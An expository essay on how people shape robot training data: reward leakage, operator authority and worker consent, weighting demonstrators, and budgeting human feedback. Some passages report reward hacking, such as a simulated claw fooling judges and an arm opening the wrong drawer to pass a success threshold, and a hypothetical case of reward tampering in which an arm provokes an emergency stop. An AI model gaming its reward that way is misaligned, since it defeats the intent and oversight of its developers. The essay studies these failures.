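A button press can leak information even when it is a deliberate label. In Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL system, the operator clicks a button on the spacemouse when the robot succeeds, and the software labels those images as successes for training a classifier. If the operator always stops moving the arm just before clicking, the classifier could learn to recognise a stationary arm instead of success. For some tasks, the team recorded extra examples of the classifier's mistakes. These would help if they included images showing a stationary arm and an unfinished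 task.

When an instructor in a recorded session, like those in DeepMind's Playhouse, says "now bring me the duck", the new instruction suggests that the solver has finished the previous task. A reward model could learn to give credit for the new instruction and ignore the state of the room. If the developers then replay the recorded instructor while an agent practises, the new instruction arrives at its recorded time whether or not the agent has done anything. This leak is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measures it.

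### A hand in the picture

*Multimodal and Force-Matched Imitation Learning with a See-Through Visuotactile Sensor* (2023) notes that when people guide a robot by hand, even their shadow in the camera images can be a problem. The effect on the policy ranges from slight harm to complete failure. In *KineDex*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a five-fingered robot hand nine tasks by moving its fingers with their own, then used software to paint the person out of the recordings. Policies trained on the edited images succeeded in 134 of 180 attempts, while those trained on the original images never succeeded.

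In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) guided two robot arms by handles and blanked out the areas around the operator's hands in the camera images. This raised the success rate from 80% to 90% for separating stacked cups and from 75% to 85% for inserting a battery. The robot cleared a table every time either way. Their cameras were above the table and on the arms, whereas Zhang and colleagues had one facing the workspace that recorded much more of the person. That may explain why the two studies' results differed, though the robots and learning methods were also different.

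Visible tracking markers have a similar effect. In *ReDOA* (2026), a policy trained on images with markers rotated a box successfully in 73.3% of attempts while the markers were present and in 53.3% after the researchers removed them.

These experiments measure dependence on a cue that later disappears, which isn't quite reward leakage. A hand visible in every frame of every demonstration carries no information about success. It leaks the reward only if its presence depends on the outcome. For example, the operator might reach in to take the mug out of the box after each success but leave it alone after a failure. A success detector trained on the last few frames could learn to rely on the sight of her sleeve. None of the three studies tests this.

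### Where leakage shades into other problems

Leakage differs from implicit supervision in that the designers have not modelled the signal. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. Their algorithm estimates how likely an interruption is in each situation and uses the estimate in planning. The passenger's behaviour would leak information into an ordinary algorithm, but this one is designed to use it. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) even treats Clever Hans as a model to follow, arguing that robots should attend to the cues people use with each other.

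An emergency stop can count both against the arm and in its favour. Suppose the developers treat a press of the stop button as evidence that the arm did something wrong, but also subtract 1 from its score at each step and end the episode at the press. Being stopped after five steps then scores −5, which is better than the −20 for boxing the mug. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this conflict by treating a stopped attempt as if the robot had stayed where it was for the remaining time, so that every attempt has the same length.

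Train-test contamination means that test examples, or near copies of them, were in the training data. A leak can inflate a test score even without contamination. If the operator reaches in after every success on both Monday and Tuesday, a detector trained on Monday's recordings will do well on Tuesday's by recognising her sleeve. The two problems are hard to separate when developers cut one recording into overlapping clips and use some for training and others for testing, because the detector may be recognising either the clip or the sleeve. Testing on new recordings that stop before anyone reaches in would rule out both problems.

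In reward hacking, the policy earns a high reward for behaviour that the designers don't want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an example from Christiano and colleagues' work, in which a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human judges thought the claw was holding the object. This wasn't leakage, because the judges' verdicts were the intended signal, even though they were wrong. With leakage, the behaviour may be exactly what the designers wanted, but they are mistaken about how the robot learned it.

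The distinction is less clear when a flawed judge also ends the episode. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that built HIL-SERL) studied a simulated arm that had to open the middle one of several drawers. It used a published training recipe that gives a penalty for each step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the episode once Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 60%. Among recorded attempts, 89% of those in which the arm opened the wrong drawer passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of the real successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earned a good score and often stopped the penalties early.

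Training with the recipe raised successes by 5.7 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. The early ending probably wasn't the main cause of the additional wrong-drawer failures, because training on Robometer's success estimate without the recipe raised them by almost as much, 10.9 points.

Reward tampering goes further, since the agent interferes with whatever produces the reward. An arm that learned to press the operator's "success" button with its elbow would be a clear case. A harder case is an arm that is penalised for each step and learns to lurch towards the operator, who then hits the emergency stop. Because of leakage, lurching increases the arm's total reward. It is also tampering if the operator counts as part of the reward mechanism rather than the robot's surroundings, and she probably should in a system that relies on her judgement.

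### Inflated results and fragile policies

A leak through episode length often does no harm to the policy. Once the arm has learned to box mugs, it doesn't need an early ending to keep doing so. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect biased recordings for tasks whose rewards are hard to define. But the leak can lead people to draw the wrong conclusions from an experiment. If Hopper gets a third of the way to expert performance without demonstrations, researchers who report a similar score with them have little reason to credit the demonstrators. Algorithms can also appear to differ in quality when they differ only in the sign of their rewards.

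A leak through the images is more dangerous, because the policy or reward model may keep relying on the cue. A success detector that has learned to recognise the operator's sleeve will be useless when the arm practises alone at night. It may reject every success, or accept a failure because a cleaner walked past.

### How to check for a leak

Inexpensive tests can catch many of these problems. For visual cues, developers can mask the person in recordings kept aside for testing and see whether the reward model's accuracy drops. They can also train a small network on only the part of the image that shows the person. If that network can predict success, then something in that region, such as a sleeve, is leaking information about the reward.

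The mask itself can become a cue. *ReDOA*'s method fills the markers with a uniform colour, which removes shadows and leaves slight edges that a policy might learn to use. A mask that appears only when there is a hand to cover would also be as informative as the hand. Yao and colleagues apply the same mask during training and when the robot works alone, so its presence reveals nothing.

Developers can prevent the end of an attempt from revealing the reward by choosing each attempt's length at random before it starts and keeping to it regardless of the outcome. Adding a random delay after each success is not enough. With a delay of up to 20 steps, the mug arm's successes would score between −20 and −40, while failures would still score −100.

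The remaining test is to train with a reward that contains no information. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) set all rewards to zero, or to their average, before studying how to learn rewards from preferences. Many offline algorithms still did surprisingly well, so the paper used the drop in performance to pick tasks in which the reward mattered, such as a maze with randomly placed goals. When the agent learns from its own practice, developers should try a constant reward of +1 per step and then −1, since a leak may help with one sign and hurt with the other. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a pair of miniature tasks for this purpose, one with each reward. An algorithm that does well on one and badly on the other has a bias towards long or short episodes.

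Li, Misra and colleagues turn the test into a score for a set of recordings. If $J^*$ is the best achievable result and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst result from training with zero, random and reversed rewards, the score is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\,0)}.$$

If the best possible result is 100, recordings that still yield 80 under the worst false reward score 5, and recordings that yield 0 score 1. A high score doesn't prove that episode length is responsible, because if every recording shows an expert at work, an algorithm that stays close to the data will do well under any reward, as happened with expert recordings of HalfCheetah. The images can still contain clues to success when the score is low, because this test discards the labels, and a sleeve that predicts success can mislead only a model that trains on them.

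## How authority shapes the data and the robot

The operator at the mug table usually works for a supervisor who sets her quota, tells her how to grip the mug, and decides when she can go home. These decisions affect what she records, and therefore what the robot learns.

Authority here means being able to tell others what to do, or having one's judgement treated as correct. Researchers and employers have authority over participants. Participants have authority over the robot, and some have more than others, depending on how the learning algorithm combines their recordings. The trained robot also learns whose instructions to accept, and it may learn to accept them from anyone.

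### Please continue

People often do what they think a researcher wants without being asked. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a researcher's hopes demand characteristics. Suppose a labeller knows that the team hopes its new policy will do better than the old one. When a mug lands on its side, she may pass the attempt if the new policy made it but fail the same result from the old one. Hiding which policy made each recording removes that cue. Other cues are part of the job, and the museum visitors were probably responding to one when their faces became easier to read once they believed they were training a game character.

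One series of experiments on open pressure used data collection as its setting. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), people at the University of Manitoba renamed computer files by hand, changing the ending from .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The research team told participants that the files were examples for a machine learning system and asked them for as much data as they could give. The team also told them three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

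Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. The researchers introduced it as highly intelligent, though a person in the next room was secretly controlling it. Anyone who tried to quit heard up to four increasingly firm replies, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." If they resumed and later tried to quit again, the replies started again from the first one.

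With the human experimenter, 86% of participants continued to the 80-minute mark, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some kept renaming files for it but said afterwards that it might have been broken.

The 46% doesn't isolate the robot's own authority, because a university had put the robot in charge. In a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, the paper raises the possibility that participants saw a person behind the robot as the real authority. *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, a 2016 follow-up by Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, is consistent with that explanation. About half the participants again continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The team found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act by itself, and suggested that its perceived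 status as an authority matters more.

Applying these results to robot training is an inference, because the machine learning system was a cover story and the main result was how long people kept going, not how good their work was. Reluctance doesn't affect the quality of a renamed file, but it may make a mug demonstration hasty or careless. If an operator records 100 episodes willingly and another 60 after asking to stop, behaviour cloning treats all 160 alike. These experiments can't show whether the last 60 would make the policy worse, but they do show that some people don't feel able to leave even when told they can.

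### Cameras on the factory floor

Factory workers have more to lose than laboratory volunteers, because their employer backs whoever hands out the cameras. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur for about $90 a month. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), she describes the third time someone told her to wear a camera at work. She learned from the NPR reporter that the footage was for training robots.

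Managers elsewhere did explain the cameras to workers, but didn't give the real purpose. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories in Delhi's industrial belt, where a start-up called Egolab.AI supplied head-mounted cameras for about two weeks. Personnel staff at one factory said that clients would see the quality of the work and order more, so everyone's pay would rise. A supervisor at the other said the cameras were for "training", without saying whose. Some managers were guessing, because their superiors hadn't told them the purpose either. A few tailors eventually opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones, and found three-minute clips of their hands and conversations.

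In its pitch to factories, Egolab said that participation was voluntary and that workers could withdraw at any time. One worker took her camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor repeatedly asked her to put it back on, much as the experimenters in Manitoba repeated their requests. Workers at one of the two companies told Scroll.in for *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* that nobody had obtained their spoken or written consent. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the firm had obtained it "in our own way" and did not elaborate.

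Companies often seem to get consent from factory managers but not from the workers themselves. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads* summarises a Guardian investigation of six factories in five Indian states. Several companies said they compensated the factories and arranged permission through management. None of the seven technology firms interviewed said it asked the workers directly.

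Asking each worker may not be enough either. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded a research institute on technology and society in Bengaluru, told Scroll.in that the people in the footage are not necessarily the people it harms, so workers need collective rights over such data. A tailor who refuses to be filmed could still lose her job to a robot trained on footage of the tailor beside her.

Some workers are paid to wear a camera. Dar, in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs*, cites reports of 250 to 350 rupees an hour in some Indian factories. The Chinese journalist 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"), describes a sewing worker whose factory added 10 yuan to her hourly pay for wearing one. Nearly everyone there soon wore a camera, and many didn't much care where the video went. They had agreed to be filmed for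 money, but it is harder to say they had agreed to train a robot, and knowing the purpose can affect whether a worker agrees. One of the tailors near Delhi said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for a robot.

Payment can also be unreliable without a written contract. Shopkeepers and tailors in a Bengaluru market, who had no written contracts, wore cameras for about five hours a day. They told Kava that the payment terms changed within days (*In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems*).

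These news reports rely on interviews, some anonymous, and two cover the same start-up and clothing company, so they can't show how common the practice is. They are still good evidence that a dataset's claim of voluntary participation can be false, or at least that the people in the footage may dispute it.

### What pressure does to the footage

Egolab also used footage from the cameras near Delhi to offer factory owners productivity reports. A sample report classed 51% of idle time as socialising and listed workers gathering near one camera wearer as a problem. Some tailors responded by repeatedly taking the headsets off and putting them back on to spoil the recordings. A manager said that no worker wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift. In the factory that Dagens describes, workers on the sewing line talked more quietly and became more conscious of their pauses and mistakes.

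A developer who buys this footage wants to see skilled people working normally, but may get footage with gaps, showing people working cautiously to satisfy a supervisor. The footage could also lack useful examples of people correcting errors. A tailor who stops to unpick a crooked seam provides such an example, but a productivity report might count this as slow work. None of the reporting examines how the footage affected a trained robot, so the size of this effect is unknown.

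Paying only for accepted video also distorts the data. 易 tried a Chinese platform that pays 20 to 45 yuan per hour of video that passes review. About half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores produced just over 20 acceptable minutes and earned less than 10 yuan, while the camera rents for 19 yuan a day at the promotional rate. Reviewers can reject footage if the view is blocked, a movement breaks the rules or a task is incomplete. People who want to earn money under those rules therefore have a reason to choose chores they can hardly fail and keep repeating them.

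### Sweets, hard puzzles and a leaderboard

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to get useful demonstrations without paying or pressuring anyone. They put a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks and let passers-by steer it with a pair of leader arms. Users signed in with a university card, completed a consent form, and did a tutorial of less than a minute. In all, 231 people contributed 817 episodes. They could leave whenever they liked, but the researchers still influenced what they did by choosing the tasks, prizes and scoring.

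The prizes were sweets, which people could keep if the robot delivered them. When two tasks were nearly identical, users spent twice as much time fetching Hi-Chews as fetching Tootsie Rolls, which an earlier survey had found less popular. Users also preferred the harder of two tasks, spending about four times as long getting Hi-Chews from a closed plastic bag as from an open bin. That ratio overstates the preference, because opening a bag, taking out a sweet and closing the bag again takes longer per attempt than reaching into a bin.

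The robot's tablet also had a leaderboard. People who looked at it gave more demonstrations, and slightly better ones on average, than people who didn't. The leaderboard may not have caused this, since people who are already keen are more likely to check their score.

Even so, users spent 36% of their time experimenting outside the set tasks and the tutorial, for instance by trying to get the robot to unwrap a sweet. The researchers gave this play a quality score of 0 and scored the rest from 1 to 3, based partly on how smooth the motion was and whether the user had to retry.

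Mirchandani and colleagues tested how useful the recordings were by comparing policies trained on expert demonstrations alone, on a mixture of expert and crowd demonstrations, and on the mixture followed by a final stage of expert demonstrations only. The first four rows show success rates over 40 attempts, and the last two show scores out of 100 that give credit for partial progress.

| Task | Experts only | Mixture | Mixture, then experts |
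|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Hi-Chew | 37.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pick up a Tootsie Roll | 42.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Pick up a Hershey's Kiss | 20 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Pick up a Hi-Chew, with the closed bag also on the table | 20 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Dispense a jelly bean into a cup | 48.9 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Take a Hi-Chew from the closed bag | 5.4 | 17.1 | 22.1 |

Simply adding the crowd's recordings made the policy worse on four of the six tasks. Giving the experts final authority produced a better policy than expert data alone on four tasks, though some of the differences are small. On the first Hi-Chew task, for example, the difference was between 15 and 17 successes out of 40 (37.5% and 42.5%).

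The incentive may explain part of the damage. The paper lists grabbing several items at once among the low-quality behaviours in the crowd's data. This is a poor demonstration of picking up one sweet, but it makes sense for someone who wants sweets. The reward attracted volunteers but also gave them a slightly different goal from the researchers'.

### The busiest operator counts most

Once the recordings are in the dataset, behaviour cloning decides how much say each person has. If operator $i$ recorded $n_i(o)$ steps at observation $o$ and chooses actions there with probabilities $\pi_i(a \mid o)$, the policy that minimises the cloning loss is

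$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \sum_i \frac{n_i(o)}{\sum_j n_j(o)}\,\pi_i(a \mid o).$$

Each operator's influence is her share of the data at that observation. Her skill doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose three operators record 200 mug episodes. A novice who is free all week records 140, a colleague records 40, and the most skilled operator, who is also in demand elsewhere, records 20. The novice grips the mug by the rim, where it sometimes slips, and the other two grip it by the handle. If each episode contains one choice of grip, the cloned policy will reach for the rim in 70% of its attempts.

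Working slowly increases a person's influence, because the loss is computed per step, not per episode. If the novice takes 200 steps per episode, the colleague 150 and the expert 100, they contribute 28,000, 6,000 and 2,000 steps. The expert recorded 10% of the episodes but less than 6% of the steps, and the novice contributed 14 times as many steps as she did. This ranking follows from the work schedule, not from a decision by anyone at the company.

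Developers can weight people by status instead of by how much data they contribute, as RECAP does when it labels every expert correction as good. They can also try to work out from the data who deserves more weight.

### Estimating who is good at the task

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a score $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy $\pi$ and that less skilled people deviate from it at random. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, demonstrator $i$ behaves as

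$$\pi_i(a \mid o) = \rho_i\,\pi(a \mid o) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

If there are ten possible actions and a good policy always picks the same one, a person with a score of 0.9 picks that action 91% of the time, and a person with a score of 0.2 picks it 28% of the time. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, the actions of a person with a lower score are spread more widely around the good policy's choices.

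The algorithm estimates each person's skill score from recordings that are labelled by who made them but not by skill. It adjusts the policy and the scores together to make all the recorded actions as probable as possible. Actions from a person with a low score have little effect on the policy, because the formula can account for them as random. If every score is 1, the method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning. In the full version, the score can vary with the observation, so the same person can score high at grasping and low at placing.

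ILEED can identify a single expert among poor demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid world with obstacles, using ten artificial demonstrators, nine of whom acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. Random demonstrators don't agree with each other, so the method can distinguish the one who acts consistently.

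The algorithm can learn the wrong behaviour when an operator's bad habits are consistent. Suppose the three mug operators differ only in whether they grip the rim or the handle. If the good policy always takes the handle, the novice's 140 rim grips have to be treated as random choices, whereas if it always takes the rim, only 60 handle grips do. The recordings are more probable if the good policy takes the rim, so the algorithm would learn to use the rim every time, score the novice near 1, and score both of the better operators near 0. Plain cloning would have used the handle in 30% of attempts. In a complete dataset, the operators' behaviour in the rest of the task would also affect their scores and might correct the mistake.

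The gains were moderate on recordings from real people. Six operators had steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, and the dataset's makers had sorted them into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs. ILEED raised the average success rate over seven combinations of the operators' data from 61.6% to 66.4%. When trained on recordings from all six, ILEED and the cloning method it was compared with both succeeded 78.0% of the time.

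The same experiment suggests that discarding weak demonstrators too quickly can be a mistake. Cloning only the two better operators' demonstrations gave a success rate of 66.0%. Adding the two worse operators' demonstrations raised it to 73.3%, and using everyone's raised it to 78.0%. In the café, by contrast, adding data from less skilled people often hurt performance. This may be because the café volunteers had practised for under a minute and had their own reasons for being there, but the robots, tasks and amounts of data also differed.

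Later methods use other signs of quality. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one method that favours movements the robot's body can reproduce, and another that uses a vision-language model to compare stretches of recording. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) uses the robot's own experience to choose among demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies present in their motion, which reveal the inefficient control typical of non-experts, and drops the low-ranked ones before training. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations performed better in simulation and on real robots, although according to the paper the measure doesn't cover every aspect of quality.

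*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also scores demonstrators' expertise without labels, using a simulated four-legged robot. If everyone was unskilled, its estimates were less accurate with fewer demonstrators, though the trained policies maintained their performance. Expertise is therefore harder to estimate in a laboratory with three operators than in a company with a hundred.

### Moving authority to the developer

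These methods arguably don't remove authority from the data, but shift influence from whoever recorded the most to whoever defined quality. ILEED favors people who are predictable. A motion measure favors efficient movement, and might give a low score to an operator who jiggles a key in a stiff lock, even though that is how the lock opens. In the café study, the researchers wrote the rules for the quality scores, and their view of a proper demonstration prevailed over that of 231 volunteers.

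The objection is strongest where good practice differs from place to place. An employee of Objectways, the Indian data company, told NPR that many people in India eat from stainless steel plates. A robot that learns to grip steel firmly could break the ceramic plates common in American homes, so the company also pays Americans to film their housework. If a dataset contained 95 Indian kitchens and five American ones, a method that relies on agreement could treat the gentle American grip as a lack of skill, even though it is right for ceramic plates.

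Leaving the data alone isn't neutral either, since plain cloning would give the five kitchens about 5% of the influence. The objection also has less force when the result is easy to check. A team can test whether its weighting helps by running the policy and seeing whether the mug ends up in the box, which doesn't depend on the developer's taste. For anything that does depend on taste, such as how firmly to grip or how fast to move near people, the developer is choosing whose habits the robot will have. It would help if developers published that choice along with the data and kept the recordings they left out, so that someone with different plates could choose again.

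### A robot that has never seen a refusal

People often object to instructions. The participants in Manitoba argued with the robot, and the tailors near Delhi took off their cameras. Few such objections reach a robot's training data, because an operator who refuses to record an episode produces no data. The recorded episodes mostly show one party giving an instruction and the other carrying it out, as the setters and solvers did in DeepMind's Playhouse.

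A policy trained this way has no examples of declining an instruction or asking who gave it. Its inputs are camera images, joint positions and a line of text, which usually don't identify the speaker. Adding a few refusals to the training data wouldn't close this imitation gap. If operators rightly ignored the 20% of instructions that came from children, a policy that couldn't identify the speaker would learn to ignore one instruction in five, whoever gave it.

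*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) tested how trained robot policies respond when they have no proper instruction to obey. The paper points out that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no example in which the right response is to wait. The team gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in all 200 episodes, and five of them completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

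Requests that sounded sensible but were impossible had a similar effect. When Jang and colleagues asked two of the policies for actions the robot couldn't perform, the robot completed one of the kitchen's other tasks in 61% to 73% of episodes. These two policies used the instruction to choose between tasks when it named a possible one, but it didn't affect whether they started.

The team tried three remedies. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six policies. Another remedy was a separate check that compared the robot's first planned movements with those the policy would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This stopped five of the six policies when the input contained no task.

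The third remedy was to supply the missing examples. During further training of one policy, the team replaced 15% of the instructions with blanks, vague sentences or random letters, and made standing still the correct action. The resulting policies never completed a task when given such inputs, and they performed ordinary tasks about as well as before. This supports the idea that the gap in the data caused the problem. But only one of three training runs produced a policy that reliably kept the arm still, and the policies still started moving when the request was impossible. They had learned to recognise certain kinds of empty request, but not to judge more generally whether to act.

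Calling any of this obedience may be too generous. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model for a humanoid robot on camera images alone. The model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model given instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could mostly infer the task from the images. As with the robot that boxes every mug regardless of the instruction, a test can reveal obedience only if the same scene allows more than one task.

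Many robots also use a larger model as a planner, which turns a request into steps before the robot moves. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on 6,069 instructions that they should have declined or queried, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model declined or queried 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a planner made specifically for robots, did so for 16.5%. Better prompts raised its rate to 93.6% without retraining, so it evidently had some unused ability to do this. However, every instruction in the benchmark was a bad one, so a high score doesn't prove that the planner would still carry out good ones.

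All of these tests concern what an instruction says. The eight categories that Yeke and colleagues use include missing objects, ambiguous requests and physical impossibility, but none concerns the speaker. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) likewise examines conflicts over an instruction's premises. Published tests of whose instructions an embodied model follows seem to be rare, though a basic one would be easy to design. The robot would hear the same sentence in the same kitchen from its owner, a visitor, a child and a television, and researchers would record whether it acted, waited or asked. To pass, the robot would need information about the speaker and training examples in which that information changed the right response.

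Developers could instead use a separate program that recognises authorised speakers and discards everyone else's words. But discarding the words could leave the policy with an empty instruction, and all six policies that Jang and colleagues tested moved when they got one. With policies like these, the program would also have to hold the arm still.

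## Which role people should take

A team that can pay for 1,000 hours of people's time has to decide how to use them. People could supply as much behaviour as possible for the robot to learn from. They could supply enough to get the robot started, then correct and judge its practice. Or they could only set goals and check results, while AI models propose the tasks and give the rewards.

### Three positions and their premises

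Supporters of behaviour at scale argue that a policy needs movements to copy, that only people can supply these in quantity, and that a big enough collection will cover most of what a robot meets. One supporter is Arian Sadeghi, the Micro1 executive who expects robots to need billions of hours of egocentric video. The need for movements is well supported. *SIMA 2* reports that ordinary Gemini models, with no training on gameplay, succeeded in only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of tasks when DeepMind gave them the controls of its training games. The claim about coverage has weaker support. *RaC* (2025) reports that performance on long tasks, and on tasks with soft objects or a lot of contact, levels off far below perfection even with thousands of expert demonstrations.

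In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık argues for taking a robot model that already has general skills and improving it with lighter kinds of feedback. Expert demonstrations are slow and costly, and most future owners of robots can't give them. But owners can say which of two attempts they prefer, and they will step in anyway when a robot is about to spill something. RECAP and Q-OIL follow a similar plan with trained operators. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds that it is most efficient to start with demonstrations, because a demonstration gives a rough idea of the whole task and comparisons can then settle the details it left ambiguous. The weak premise is that judgements take little effort to collect, since Bıyık concedes that each one carries little information and the robot may therefore need many more rounds of interaction.

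DeepMind's SIMA 2 team wants AI to take over more of the work, because people can't demonstrate every skill in every new setting. A large model with broad knowledge of the world can suggest sensible tasks and recognise success, and an agent that already succeeds occasionally can improve from its own scored attempts. This approach depends heavily on the model that scores the attempts, because the agent will learn whatever that model rewards.

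### What an hour produces

A labeller who watches three-minute episodes at normal speed and marks each as a success or a failure can label 20 in an hour. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so she supplies at most 20 bits. If the robot succeeds nine times out of ten, the labels are more predictable and carry only about nine bits in total. An operator who steers the robot through one three-minute demonstration at ten actions a second produces 1,800 action targets.

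| How a person spends the hour | What it yields |
|---|---|
| Steering without a break | 36,000 action targets |
| Watching a robot and steering for a quarter of the time | 9,000 action targets |
| Marking success after watching 3-minute episodes in full | at most 20 bits |
| Marking success from the last ten seconds of each episode | at most 360 bits |
| Choosing the better of two movements, one question every 45 seconds | at most 80 bits |

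Neither count measures how useful the data is. Most action targets are nearly the same as the ones before them, since an arm moving left is usually still moving left a tenth of a second later. The fiftieth tidy demonstration with a mug may add 1,800 targets without improving the policy.

A few bits of human feedback can improve a robot greatly if it already sometimes does the right thing. Lee and colleagues started with an arm that had trained on a large set of demonstrations but put a toy monkey on a towel in only 5% of attempts. It practised for 6,000 steps, in episodes of at most 70 steps, while a person marked whether each episode succeeded. Its success rate rose to 75%. If every episode ran to the limit, the person gave about 86 marks, or at most 86 bits. The same number of bits would be nearly useless to an untrained arm that never reached the monkey.

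A bit of information about the goal also serves a different purpose from an action target. Jeon and colleagues explain that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one comparison can rule out half of the possible rewards. Twenty perfectly chosen and correctly answered comparisons could therefore cut a million candidates down to about one. The robot would then know what the person wants but might not know how to do it.

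The number of training targets a recording provides also depends on the algorithm. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains reward models on six kinds of feedback, and it treats demonstrated behaviour as preferable to random behaviour. A recording that provides 1,800 targets for behaviour cloning provides only comparisons with random behaviour when used this way.

### Studies that hold human effort fixed

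A fairer comparison gives each method the same amount of people's time and measures the resulting policy. *TANDEM* (2026) writes this as a budget problem:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}}\; J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}} c(\tau) \le B.$$

Here $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$ is the average success rate of the policy trained on dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $c(\tau)$ is the teleoperation time needed to collect demonstration $\tau$, and $B$ is the time available. This budget doesn't count time spent watching or resetting. TANDEM lets a planning program carry out the parts of a task it can manage and call an operator for the rest.

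*HIL-UMI* (2026) measured collection time on four real tasks, comparing ordinary demonstrations with demonstrations that people aimed at the current policy's weak spots. For folding a towel, an hour of targeted collection yielded about 39,000 frames, compared with 52,000 for ordinary demonstrations. Even so, the average task score kept rising with targeted collection, while with ordinary demonstrations it plateaued and for a time fell. *RaC* found a larger difference. Its policies, trained on recordings of people recovering from errors and correcting them, beat the previous best method with a tenth of the collection time, on tasks that included hanging a shirt and sealing an airtight lid.

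Both results favour corrections over more of the same demonstrations. The evidence on judgements is more mixed. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), people trained a robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The researchers chose the amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with either. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports that people rated the robot trained on the mixture as better at the task, but did not find the method significantly easier. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question. Because the amounts were not matched by the effort they required from real people, the study is only indirect evidence about value per hour.

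How tiring a role appears depends on whether researchers measure physical or mental effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who corrected a robot arm by hand. But *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* found that evaluating a robot's behaviour was more mentally demanding and less usable than the other kinds of teaching it tested, while showing and categorising were the least demanding. Someone who dislikes moving a robot arm by hand may be happy to answer questions for ten minutes but exhausted after two hours.

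Asking people better questions helps robots learn. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot learned a better reward from ten answers if it told people which feature it was unsure about, though some participants disliked having to focus on one feature. Bıyık reports that letting people comment in ordinary language was almost twice as fast as asking them to compare attempts, because they had to watch only one. They could also say which aspect mattered, as in "cut the slices larger".

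These studies leave partly unanswered the question of which role people should take. None of them includes a direct test, which would give similar people the same number of hours to steer, correct or label on one robot, and would count the time spent watching and resetting.

### How people and Gemini trained SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA 2, from December 2025, is the best case for handing task-setting and reward over to models, but it also shows how much work people had to do first. Most of its training data was human recordings. Some came from free play and setter-solver pairs, as for the first SIMA. In other sessions, players started from a saved point in the game with a specific task, such as crafting a stone axe. These sessions ended when time ran out or the player decided the task was done, which is the sort of ending that can cause reward leakage.

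People also judged recordings by marking success or choosing the better of two attempts. In another job, participants started at random points in a game, explored, and suggested tasks someone could do from there. The team kept the tasks that a person could finish within a time limit and used them for reinforcement learning, with programs checking the results. Gemini had a smaller part at this stage, adding examples of reasoning and dialogue to a selection of successful recordings so that the agent could explain itself and follow less direct instructions.

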